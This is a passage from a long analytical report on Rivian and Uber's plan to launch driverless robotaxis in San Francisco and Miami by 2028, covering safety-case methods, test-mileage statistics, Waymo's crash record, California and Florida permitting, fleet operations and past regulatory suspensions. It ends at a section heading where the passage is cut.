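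Companies that test autonomous cars in California have had to report their miles and disengagements, times when a safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off. The requirement doesn't cover miles that owners drive with Level 2 features, so Rivian can collect a huge number of them without reporting them.

When Rivian reported its financial results for the third quarter of 2026, it gave no measurements of its self-driving progress. Scaringe refused to give the criteria for Uber's payments, according to Tessier, but said that progress was fully on schedule compared with Rivian's internal plan. Outsiders can't check this because the plan isn't public.

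### Signs of a Level 4 program

The best public sign of work in the launch cities is Rivian's "expert fleets", as Philbin called them. Castillo reported that they already drive in San Francisco, Miami and Chicago and help Rivian fine-tune its model for particular conditions. The name suggests that skilled people drive the cars so the model can copy them. It isn't clear whether the system also drives these cars while an employee supervises, which would be much closer to Level 4 testing.

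About two years before a launch, a company should have prototypes with nearly final sensors and computers, and safety drivers should be testing them on the streets where the service will open. Engineers should also be cutting power and disabling sensors on a test track to see whether the car can still stop safely. The company wouldn't normally need to have empty cars on public streets yet.

| Sign of progress | Public evidence in December 2026 |
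|---|---|
| Prototypes with the third-generation platform | Yes, lidar test cars are on the road |
| Whole trips under supervision in ordinary traffic | Demonstrations, with release to a few owners due this month |
| Safety drivers testing a Level 4 system in both cities | Unclear, though Rivian has fleets in both |
| Fewer interventions with each software version | No figures |
| A stated operating domain for each city | None |
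| Safe stops after a steering, braking or power failure | No results |
| Trials of remote assistance with Uber | None announced |
| Tests with an empty driver's seat | None announced, but it is early for this |

Some of the missing work may well be happening in private. Rivian has little reason to publish results that would help competitors or worry investors, and its contract with Uber covers many subjects that neither company discusses publicly. The table is therefore stronger evidence of how much Rivian discloses than of how far its engineering has got. But several of these tests have to happen on public streets, so they will become harder to hide as the launch approaches.

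If Rivian wanted to open the service in December 2028, after a year of testing with safety drivers and then six months with no one at the wheel, the safety drivers would have to start by roughly June 2027. They would need cars with the robotaxi's own sensors, computer and backup systems. If Rivian is still testing only ordinary R2s at the end of 2027, it will have to shorten one of those periods, start with a very small operating domain or launch late.

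## Showing that the car is safe without a driver

Deadly crashes are too rare for any road test Rivian could finish by 2028 to prove that a driverless R2 kills fewer people than human drivers do. Rivian will have to rely on other evidence, such as equipment tests, simulation and records of less serious crashes. Its contract with Uber requires it to write a safety case, regardless of how "proven autonomy quality" ends up affecting Uber's payments.

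### How a safety case works

The best-known guide to writing a safety case is UL 4600, a voluntary standard from the American safety organization UL. The latest edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists subjects the case should cover but sets no maximum crash rate. UL says its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, so a developer could meet all of them and still put an unsafe car on the road.

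A safety case begins with a claim about one version of a car doing one job in one place. Rivian might claim that an R2 with certain sensors and a certain software version can safely carry Uber passengers in part of San Francisco, at stated hours and in stated weather. "Safely" means without unreasonable risk. Engineers measure risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but someone still has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

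The developer then lists what could go wrong. Waymo sorts hazards into three classes, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explained. Architectural hazards come from the car's equipment, behavioral hazards from how it drives, and operational hazards from the service around it. For each hazard, the developer makes a smaller claim and backs it with evidence. Here is how Rivian might handle one hazard of each class:

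| Hazard | Rivian's claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural: main power fails on a steep hill | Backup power runs the brakes and steering until the car has stopped | Repeated power cuts on a test track, at different speeds and slopes | One connector that can disable both supplies |
| Behavioral: a cyclist passes on the right as the car turns | The car detects the cyclist and waits | Track tests with dummies, simulation, recordings from both cities | Weak detection at night, since the lidar faces forward |
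| Operational: a remote assistant approves a blocked path | The car refuses advice that would cause a crash | Trials with Uber's staff, including deliberately bad advice | Slower video in service than in the trials |

A developer who treats hazards one at a time can miss their combined risk. Suppose a car has 1,000 unrelated hazards, and each causes a crash once every 100 million miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause a crash every 100,000 miles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) noted that ISO 26262, the standard Rivian followed in designing its chip, doesn't explicitly require a developer to add up the risk of the whole system.

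Rivian's experience with driver assistance will be of limited help here. To show that those systems were safe, carmakers could mostly collect the documents that existing standards required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) warned that collecting these documents is no longer enough once the car drives itself.

The last step is independent review, which matters because a company arguing for its own product will be tempted to pick favorable evidence. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case program and its remote assistance, according to Waymo (2025). An audit like this is good evidence that a company's process is sound, but weaker evidence of how often its cars will crash.

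### How Waymo decides that the driver can leave

The industry has no agreed way to decide when a car is safe enough to remove the driver, as Waymo (2025) acknowledged when it published its own test. Waymo judges each new combination of software, hardware and vehicle against twelve criteria, which *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

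To meet some of the criteria, Waymo's engineers must have analyzed the hazards, tested every requirement, dealt with cybersecurity weaknesses and resolved known bugs. Other criteria concern the driving. Waymo compares the car with an attentive, sober driver in simulated conflicts that another road user starts. It predicts crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares the result with human rates. It also examines traffic violations, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car stops where it shouldn't or gets stranded.

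The managers responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board approves the targets before the review begins and decides on the release at the end. A single bad event can block a launch, as has happened at Waymo.

The board also decides how to launch. It can exclude driving in dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, or cap the miles the fleet may drive in each city. A cap limits the harm if the prediction was too optimistic. For example, if the fleet actually averages one serious crash every million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of a serious crash before the next review.

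Favarò and colleagues left out Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the method but not how strict it is. Rivian could copy all twelve criteria and still set its targets too low. Rivian also lacks Waymo's years of driverless operation, which Waymo uses to check its predictions.

### How many miles a proof would take

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, contains the best-known calculation of how far a driverless car must drive to show that it is safe. It starts with the most favorable case, in which nothing goes wrong during the test.

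If a car has a certain event with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives:

*p* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a developer's cars have had no crashes, the statistical "rule of three" can be used to estimate an upper limit on their crash rate. After three million miles without a crash, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the true crash rate is no more than one per million miles.

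In the United States, 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Showing that a car does no worse would take about 273 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need about 55 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimated a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles and 61 years.

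A year without a death in the same fleet could rule out only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the rate for human drivers.

Comparing the car with human drivers takes far fewer miles for more common events. The other human rates below are Waymo's estimates for San Francisco streets, excluding freeways. They count vehicles involved in crashes, while the death rate counts people killed.

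| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (United States) | 0.011 | 273 million | 55 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.39 | 7.7 million | 18 months |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.93 | 1.6 million | 4 months |
| Crash with any reported injury | 6.71 | 450,000 | 5 weeks |

A fleet could therefore learn something useful about injuries within weeks. But even an excellent robotaxi will sometimes have an injury crash, if only because another driver hits it, and the developer then needs more miles to rule out luck as the reason for a good record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. Applying their formula to the San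 Francisco rate for injury crashes gives about 18 million miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly four years to drive.

### What simulation and minor crashes can add

Developers can't wait 55 years, so they also study less severe events. But a computer may have a different mix of crashes from people. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions make up about half of the injury crashes involving its cars, but only about a sixth of those it would expect from human drivers. A rear-end bump is much less likely to kill someone than a collision at an intersection, so a developer can't use the human ratio of minor crashes to deaths to estimate how many deaths its cars would cause. Minor crashes are still useful for finding faults, and a high rate of them is a good reason to stop.

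Simulation can find a bad driving system quickly. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It had perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so real cameras and radars could only have made the result worse.

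It is hard to prove in simulation that a car is safe. If the other drivers in the simulation brake slightly too readily, a car that would crash once every 100,000 miles on the road might appear to crash once every million miles. A developer can check the simulator against common events, but has few real examples of the deadliest ones.

Reconstructing real crashes partly gets around this. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but people had caused all of these crashes, so the method can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only software would cause.

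### Waymo's record against human drivers

The strongest evidence that driverless cars can be safe comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes by all drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
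|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals on graphs, so the intervals given here are approximate. They assume about 3, 80 and 183 crashes, the counts that best fit Waymo's published percentages. The first interval is wide because it depends on only about three crashes. The intervals account only for chance, not for any errors in the human benchmark.

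That benchmark is the easiest part to criticize because it relies on an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. But even without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Critics can also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reported that, in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The comparison with recent cars partly answers the objection,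 but nobody has a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Some limits of Waymo's comparison are harder to remove. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also combine results from years of different software and hardware. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 273 million needed in the RAND-style calculation, which assumes no deaths over that distance.

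Waymo's employees did the main analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because NHTSA requires companies to report these crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counts. The method has passed peer review several times, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) noted that the largest reduction in that paper was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Only a very large error could turn an 82% reduction into an increase, so the safety benefit is almost certainly real for the places and conditions Waymo has covered.

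Waymo's record doesn't show that an R2 is safe, because that record comes from Waymo's whole system, including its sensors, software, maps, remote staff and depots. The R2 will have one forward-facing lidar, a different driving model and a map that it builds as it drives. Waymo's data also doesn't include Miami.

Waymo's success may make Rivian's task harder, because the public will compare the two companies. If an R2 were only as safe as San Francisco's human drivers, it would have about ten times as many injury crashes per mile as a Waymo there.

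### Why disengagements and supervised miles mislead

Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017, according to *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018). That works out to one disengagement every 210 miles and about 127 disengagements for every accident.

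Most disengagements didn't lead to an accident, but the number of disengagements doesn't show how many would have if the driver had waited. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and another tells them to wait until a crash seems likely. The second could report fewer disengagements even if its software is worse.

A better method is to simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. If engineers find that 3 of 1,000 takeovers prevented a crash, they can compare that number with human crash rates. Waymo includes simulated crashes of this kind in its predictions. The result still depends on how well the simulator predicts the next few seconds, including what other drivers would have done.

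Supervised miles have the same flaw, because even 300 million miles of point-to-point driving with very few crashes wouldn't show how many crashes Rivian's customers had prevented by taking over.

### Why changes to the car weaken old evidence

The rule of three applies only if the car stays the same throughout the test. Suppose a developer drives two million miles without a serious crash and then installs new software. Strictly, those miles don't count towards the new version, because the update might fix ten faults but add one that is worse than all of them.

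When developers change the software, they reuse some of their earlier evidence by running the new version on old recordings, repeating the simulations and looking for situations in which it does worse. This works reasonably well for a small update on the same sensors, but less well for a new sensor set, because the old recordings don't contain what the new sensors would have detected. For a new sensor set or vehicle model, Waymo may add reviews to its usual twelve criteria.

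Rivian faces this kind of break because the robotaxi's sensors, computer and driving model will all differ from those in the cars that supplied most of Rivian's recordings.

### How many relevant miles Rivian could collect

Rivian has not published a forecast of its test miles, so this rough estimate uses assumed numbers throughout. Assume customers start getting lidar-equipped R2s in July 2027, at a steady rate of 5,000 cars a month, and each car covers 1,000 miles a month. Assume also that owners use the supervised system for 20% of those miles, and that 2% of all driving is in San Francisco and Miami.

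| Deliveries begin | Robotaxi launch | All miles in lidar R2s | With the system on | With the system on in the launch cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | January 2028 | 90 million | 18 million | 360,000 |
| End of 2027 | December 2028 | 360 million | 72 million | 1.4 million |
| July 2027 | December 2028 | 723 million | 145 million | 2.9 million |

The total number of miles grows quickly because the fleet is growing too, so a few months' delay in deliveries cuts the total by a large share. But a person would be supervising the car for all of these miles, and the car may lack the robotaxi's backup systems.

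The most relevant miles come from robotaxi prototypes. If Rivian had 100 of them by June 2027 and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 million miles in a year of testing with safety drivers and 2.5 million in the next six months with nobody at the wheel. This is optimistic, since Rivian has announced no such fleet and would probably take the drivers out of only a few cars at first.

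Human drivers would have about 17 injury crashes over 2.5 million miles in San Francisco. If Rivian's cars drove all 2.5 million driverless miles there, they could have up to nine injury crashes and Rivian could still be 95% confident that they did better than human drivers. If they were as safe as Waymo's cars, Rivian would expect about two.

The evidence on more serious crashes would be weak. Human drivers would have only about one crash with a serious injury over that distance, so Rivian could easily have none by luck. Even if there were no deaths, Rivian could rule out only death rates more than about 110 times the national average.

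Those figures also assume that the software never changes. If Rivian used three versions during the six months, each would have only about 830,000 miles. At launch, Rivian would know a fair amount about minor injuries but have very little direct evidence about deaths. Its safety case would have to rely mainly on track tests, simulation and review, and its first passengers would in effect be part of the test. A tight mileage cap would be sensible, even if Uber wanted to grow faster.

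### Signs that the driver is leaving too early

Rivian hasn't announced any driverless tests, so most of these signs couldn't appear yet. They will be worth looking for in 2027 and 2028:

- Rivian announces a date for removing the driver before it has set the results the car must reach, or relaxes its targets after a bad test.
- The software or sensors change shortly before the first driverless trips, and Rivian doesn't repeat the earlier tests.
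- The miles it cites come mostly from private cars, freeways or other cities.
- It reports disengagements but not crashes by severity, or doesn't simulate what would have happened without each takeover.
- The safety driver moves to the passenger seat, a following car or a remote desk, and still has to prevent crashes.
- Test cars often block traffic or need staff to collect them.
- Everyone who can delay the launch also has a bonus or a deadline that depends on it.
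- Uber adds cars before Rivian has enough results from the first ones to know whether its predictions were right.

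## Getting permits and running the service in San Francisco and Miami

In San Francisco, two state agencies must give permission before Rivian and Uber can charge for a driverless ride. Florida has no such process, so service could start many months earlier in Miami. The San Francisco launch is more likely than Miami's to be delayed past 2028.

### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous car may use public roads. It adopted new rules on 28 April, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

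| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | DMV | Tests with a safety driver, no fares | Insurance, closed-course tests, description of the safety case |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with an empty driver's seat, no fares | 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Operation outside a test program | 50,000 more miles with no driver |
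| Pilot | CPUC | Free rides for the public | A DMV testing permit |
| Deployment | CPUC | Paid rides | A DMV deployment permit and an approved passenger safety plan |

The CPUC issues each of its permits in two versions, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without.

For the first California DMV permit, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The company must already have tested its cars off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those of the planned operating domain. The application fee is $3,600.

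California has a new mileage minimum for light vehicles, which requires at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must drive those miles throughout the operating domain it is applying for, so Rivian couldn't complete them all on easy suburban roads and then start service in downtown San Francisco.

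The distance should be easy to cover. Ten prototypes each driving 100 miles a day would finish each 50,000-mile half in 50 days. But completing the miles would be weak evidence of safety, since even a car no safer than human drivers would probably drive 50,000 miles in San Francisco without an injury crash. The DMV will have to rely on the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review.

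Few companies get through all the steps. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed 30 companies that could test with a safety driver in March 2025. Six could test without one, and three had deployment permits. Of those three, only Waymo could run a driverless service in San Francisco.

### How long approval takes

Nuro, which supplies the driving system for Uber's Lucid robotaxis, began testing the Lucid Gravity with safety drivers in December 2025, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. By early May 2026, the DMV had allowed it to test the car without a driver, and the CPUC had allowed it to carry passengers with a driver present.

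Rivian probably can't match those five months. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* reported that Nuro already had a driverless permit for its delivery robots, so the DMV only had to update it. Nuro also had nearly 100 Gravity test vehicles. The permission covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, so it doesn't include San Francisco.

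Permission to charge fares takes longer. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, for Waymo. Waymo then filed *Advice Letter 0004*, asking the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's approval. Ars Technica (2026) reported that in the meantime Waymo could carry Californians in the Ojai but couldn't charge them.

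Waymo was the most experienced applicant in California and was only changing an existing service. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) took eight months to decide on Waymo's original request to charge for driverless rides, filed in December 2022.

Suppose Rivian applies to the DMV two months after removing the safety driver, the DMV takes another two months, and the CPUC takes nine. To charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in December 2028, Rivian would have to remove the driver by November 2027. A full year of testing with safety drivers before that would have had to start last month.

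The two-month DMV review is a guess, because the testing rules give the department ten business days to check that an application is complete but set no deadline for approving or rejecting it. The CPUC might also decide faster on a small service in one city than it did on Waymo's large expansion. Even so, it looks unrealistic for Rivian to remove the driver in mid-2028 and charge for rides in San Francisco by December.

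The companies could still announce a San Francisco launch in 2028 if they offered free rides or kept a safety driver in the car. Either would be progress, but not the paid driverless service that most people would call a robotaxi.

### What Rivian and Uber hold

Neither Rivian nor Uber was on the DMV's March 2025 list. Rivian could have obtained a DMV testing permit since then, although it doesn't appear to have announced one. Neither company appears in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* either, but that list is undated and doesn't include Nuro's 2026 permit.

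Uber once had a testing permit, but it stopped testing after its fatal crash in 2018, and the permit expired on 31 March that year, according to Automotive Fleet.

California requires a drivered testing permit for any car designed to reach Level 3 or higher, even with a safety driver at the wheel. Rivian's "expert fleet" in San Francisco doesn't need one if people do the driving or the system is only Level 2. If Rivian appears on the list of permit holders, it has probably started testing a Level 4 system there or is about to.

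Waymo, Zoox and Nuro each deal with both agencies themselves. Rivian and Uber's contract divides the permits between them, so they will have to settle with the CPUC which company applies for the passenger permit. That decision could affect which company is held responsible for a crash.

### Florida's law and Miami's powers

Florida's autonomous-vehicle law, rewritten in 2019, lets a car drive with no person inside and treats the automated system as its operator. The car must meet federal safety standards, and it must be able to obey traffic laws and to stop safely if the system fails. A driverless car on a ride-hailing network needs at least $1 million of liability insurance.

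Florida doesn't require a special testing permit, a minimum number of test miles or state review of the safety case. Rivian and Uber could legally start charging passengers as soon as they had insured and registered the cars and judged the service ready.

Miami and Miami-Dade County can do little to stop robotaxis, because Florida law bars local governments from imposing their own taxes, fees or other requirements on autonomous vehicles. Airports and seaports may still charge reasonable fees, in line with what similar services pay, and decide where cars wait and pick up passengers. A robotaxi company therefore needs an arrangement with Miami International Airport, one of the area's most valuable destinations.

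San Francisco's city government also can't veto a robotaxi service, but a company must tell local authorities which roads and hours it will use. The city does control its airport, where Waymo had to sign a separate permit in September 2025. The permit set out three stages, beginning with a specialist behind the wheel and ending with paying passengers.

Florida's light rules make a 2028 launch in Miami easier, but it would show mainly that Rivian and Uber had accepted Rivian's evidence. A San Francisco launch would be more informative because two agencies would also have accepted it.

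### Federal rules

Car manufacturers in the US certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they don't need federal safety approval before selling them. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags, but not how well an automated system drives. Once a car is on sale, NHTSA can test it, investigate defects and order recalls.

Some federal safety standards assume that a person is driving. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox had to ask NHTSA for an exemption. A manufacturer with the usual kind of exemption may sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and at that rate supplying Uber's 10,000 robotaxis would take four years.

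If the R2 robotaxi keeps its wheel and pedals, Rivian can certify it much as it certifies the ordinary R2, and a technician or police officer can drive it away if it gets stranded. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to confirm that the driving system doesn't disable any required safety equipment.

This also makes Rivian less dependent on Congress. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, proposed raising the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and requiring developers to have a safety case. NHTSA is revising several standards for cars without manual controls. These measures would help Zoox and Tesla more than Rivian.

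Companies must also report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and Rivian's contract with Uber refers to the third amended version. If the automated system was on shortly before a crash, the company has five days to report any death, trip to the hospital, inflated airbag or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes can go into a monthly report. The order applies in both California and Florida, so these reports will be one of the few public sources on how the R2 performs in Miami.

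### Hills, fog and flooded streets

San Francisco has streets so steep that a car's front sensors point at the sky as it nears the top. The R2's lidar can't detect a pedestrian just beyond the crest, so the car has to slow down before its sensors can show whether anyone is there. It also has to share streets with cable cars and light-rail trains, which can't swerve, and find places to stop where delivery vans fill the curb. Summer fog can cover the western neighborhoods while downtown is clear, so a trip may begin inside the operating domain and end outside it.

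Miami is flat, and much of it has wide, straight roads. The main problems for a robotaxi service are heavy rain and flooding. The city gets about 67 inches of rain a year, almost three times as much as San Francisco, and much of it falls in short, violent storms. The highest autumn tides can also push seawater up through the drains on low streets, even on sunny days, so a service that stopped only for rain would still encounter flooded roads.

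Cars have trouble judging how deep the water is. A camera mostly captures reflections, and laser pulses may bounce away from the surface or return from it without revealing the road underneath. A detailed map made on a dry day would help, because the car could compare the water level with the known height of the road. This is one of the better reasons for Rivian to map Miami in advance.

Even detailed maps don't guarantee that a robotaxi will avoid flooded roads. Waymo, which uses such maps, recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May 2026 after a software fault led some of them to drive onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported.

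A company can begin with a narrower operating domain. In March 2025 the DMV let Zoox test without a driver in part of San Francisco's South of Market district, at up to 45 mph, in clear weather or light rain and fog. Among the companies with driverless testing permits, only Waymo had approval for all rain and fog. Approval limited to light rain might be enough for a useful service in San Francisco, where summers are dry. In Miami, the same limit would suspend service on many summer afternoons, often when people most wanted a ride.

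### Keeping the cars on the road

Even if the R2 can drive without a map made in advance, someone will have to keep an up-to-date record of legal pickup points, gates, temporary closures and streets to avoid during a parade. California requires companies to have a process for updating the location and map data their cars use.

Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week in May, according to the Miami Herald. Across 3,800 cars, that is about 19 trips per car per day. If Rivian and Uber launched with 30 cars that were just as busy, they would provide around 560 trips a day. In late 2025, Waymo was already averaging more than 33,000 trips a day in the Bay Area and Los Angeles combined, based on the monthly figure in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

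Each car has to return to a depot for charging, cleaning and inspection. If 100 R2s each drove 200 miles a day and used 0.35 kilowatt-hours per mile, including power for the computer, each would need 70 kilowatt-hours a day, or 84 minutes on a 50-kilowatt charger. Charging them all within the 12 quietest hours would require at least 12 chargers and about 600 kilowatts of power. A new electrical connection of that size can take many months, so Uber or its fleet partners should choose sites well before the cars are ready.

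Cleaning also takes a lot of work. Two 15-minute cleanings per car per day would keep about six people busy on eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent repairing tires, wiping sensors and returning lost phones. Human drivers do much of this work unpaid between rides.

Depots should also be close to passengers. If each of those cars made two ten-mile round trips a day to a cheap site outside the city, a tenth of its driving would earn nothing.

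### Remote assistance and stranded cars

Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A new service would require more assistants per car because its cars would need help more often and a small team can't handle a sudden rush of requests as easily as a large one.

For example, if each of 100 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, fewer than two assistants would be busy on average. But requests come at random, so with four people on duty, about one in ten would have to wait, compared with about one in 30 with five. To keep five people on duty around the clock, Uber would need to employ 20 or more, and in Miami some of them should speak Spanish.

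Remote assistants can be overwhelmed when many cars get stuck at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant, and Waymo said afterward that the spike in requests had caused delays. Cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. Rivian and Uber could rehearse such an event, but they can't hire enough people to answer every car at once, so the software has to be able to handle most of it without help.

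California's rules affect how Rivian and Uber divide the work. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), remote assistants need only an ordinary driver's license, while people who steer or brake from a distance need a state permit. An assistant must also be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer, here Rivian, but the contract makes Uber the employer. Rivian would therefore have to formally authorize Uber's staff and make sure they are trained for each type of request. The safety case must also describe the average and maximum delay on the connection between the car and the assistant.

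Since July 2026, driverless companies applying for permits have also had to make promises to the emergency services:

- Staff answer a dedicated phone line within 30 seconds, whenever a car is on the road.
- A firefighter or police officer beside the car can reach the same staff by voice within 30 seconds.
- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request.

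The company must also publish instructions for first responders, including how to disconnect the battery, free a trapped passenger and move the car. Police can now cite the company for a moving violation when there is no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

California counts it as an "immobilization" when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue unless someone collects or drives it. A company applying for a deployment permit must list its immobilizations from the past year. Rivian will therefore need crews close enough to reach a blocked street quickly, even during testing, when the cars bring in no revenue.

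### How Cruise lost its permission

In August 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, won approval to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. It lost its driverless permits less than three months later.

On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. It dragged the woman about 20 feet and stopped on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

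Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by the company later found that its staff had tried to play the full video, but had connection problems in some meetings, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging to the DMV.

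On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned that month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

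The DMV might well have restricted Cruise over the dragging alone, since it showed that a standard maneuver could make an injury much worse. But the loss of trust made it far harder for Cruise to recover, because regulators depend on a company's own recordings to understand what its car did.

Rivian and Uber could repeat this mistake unintentionally. After a crash, Rivian would have the driving recordings, while Uber's staff might have spoken to the passenger and advised the car. The contract says the companies will keep separate relationships with government agencies. It also requires an incident response plan for each city. The plan should specify who collects the evidence, who calls the regulators and how the companies check that their accounts agree.

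### Losing the freeways

Regulators can also take away part of a permit. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

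Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by filing a recall in June, after 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Some of its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into active work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year, and then the same kind of mistake happened again.

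The DMV called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard", which lets it act before finishing its investigation. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries on Route 101, so a company can lose permission because of the risk of future harm. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably recognize construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has not set a date for that return.

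Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere, including Miami, where the California DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's cars run related software in every city, so a fault that a regulator finds in one city may exist in the others.

The Rivian contract lets the companies suspend their work in a city where a regulator has withdrawn approval. Uber must then make reasonable efforts to move the affected cars to another city. With only two cities at launch, the cars could only go to the other one, and they might have to stay parked there too if the problem was in the driving software.

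## Judging the 2028 date: other companies' records and analysts' views

The best-known companies that have carried the public in driverless cars in the United States took between five and eleven years to start, and all of them started later than they had said they would. Rivian plans to start about two years after its first release of point-to-point driving.

### How long other companies took

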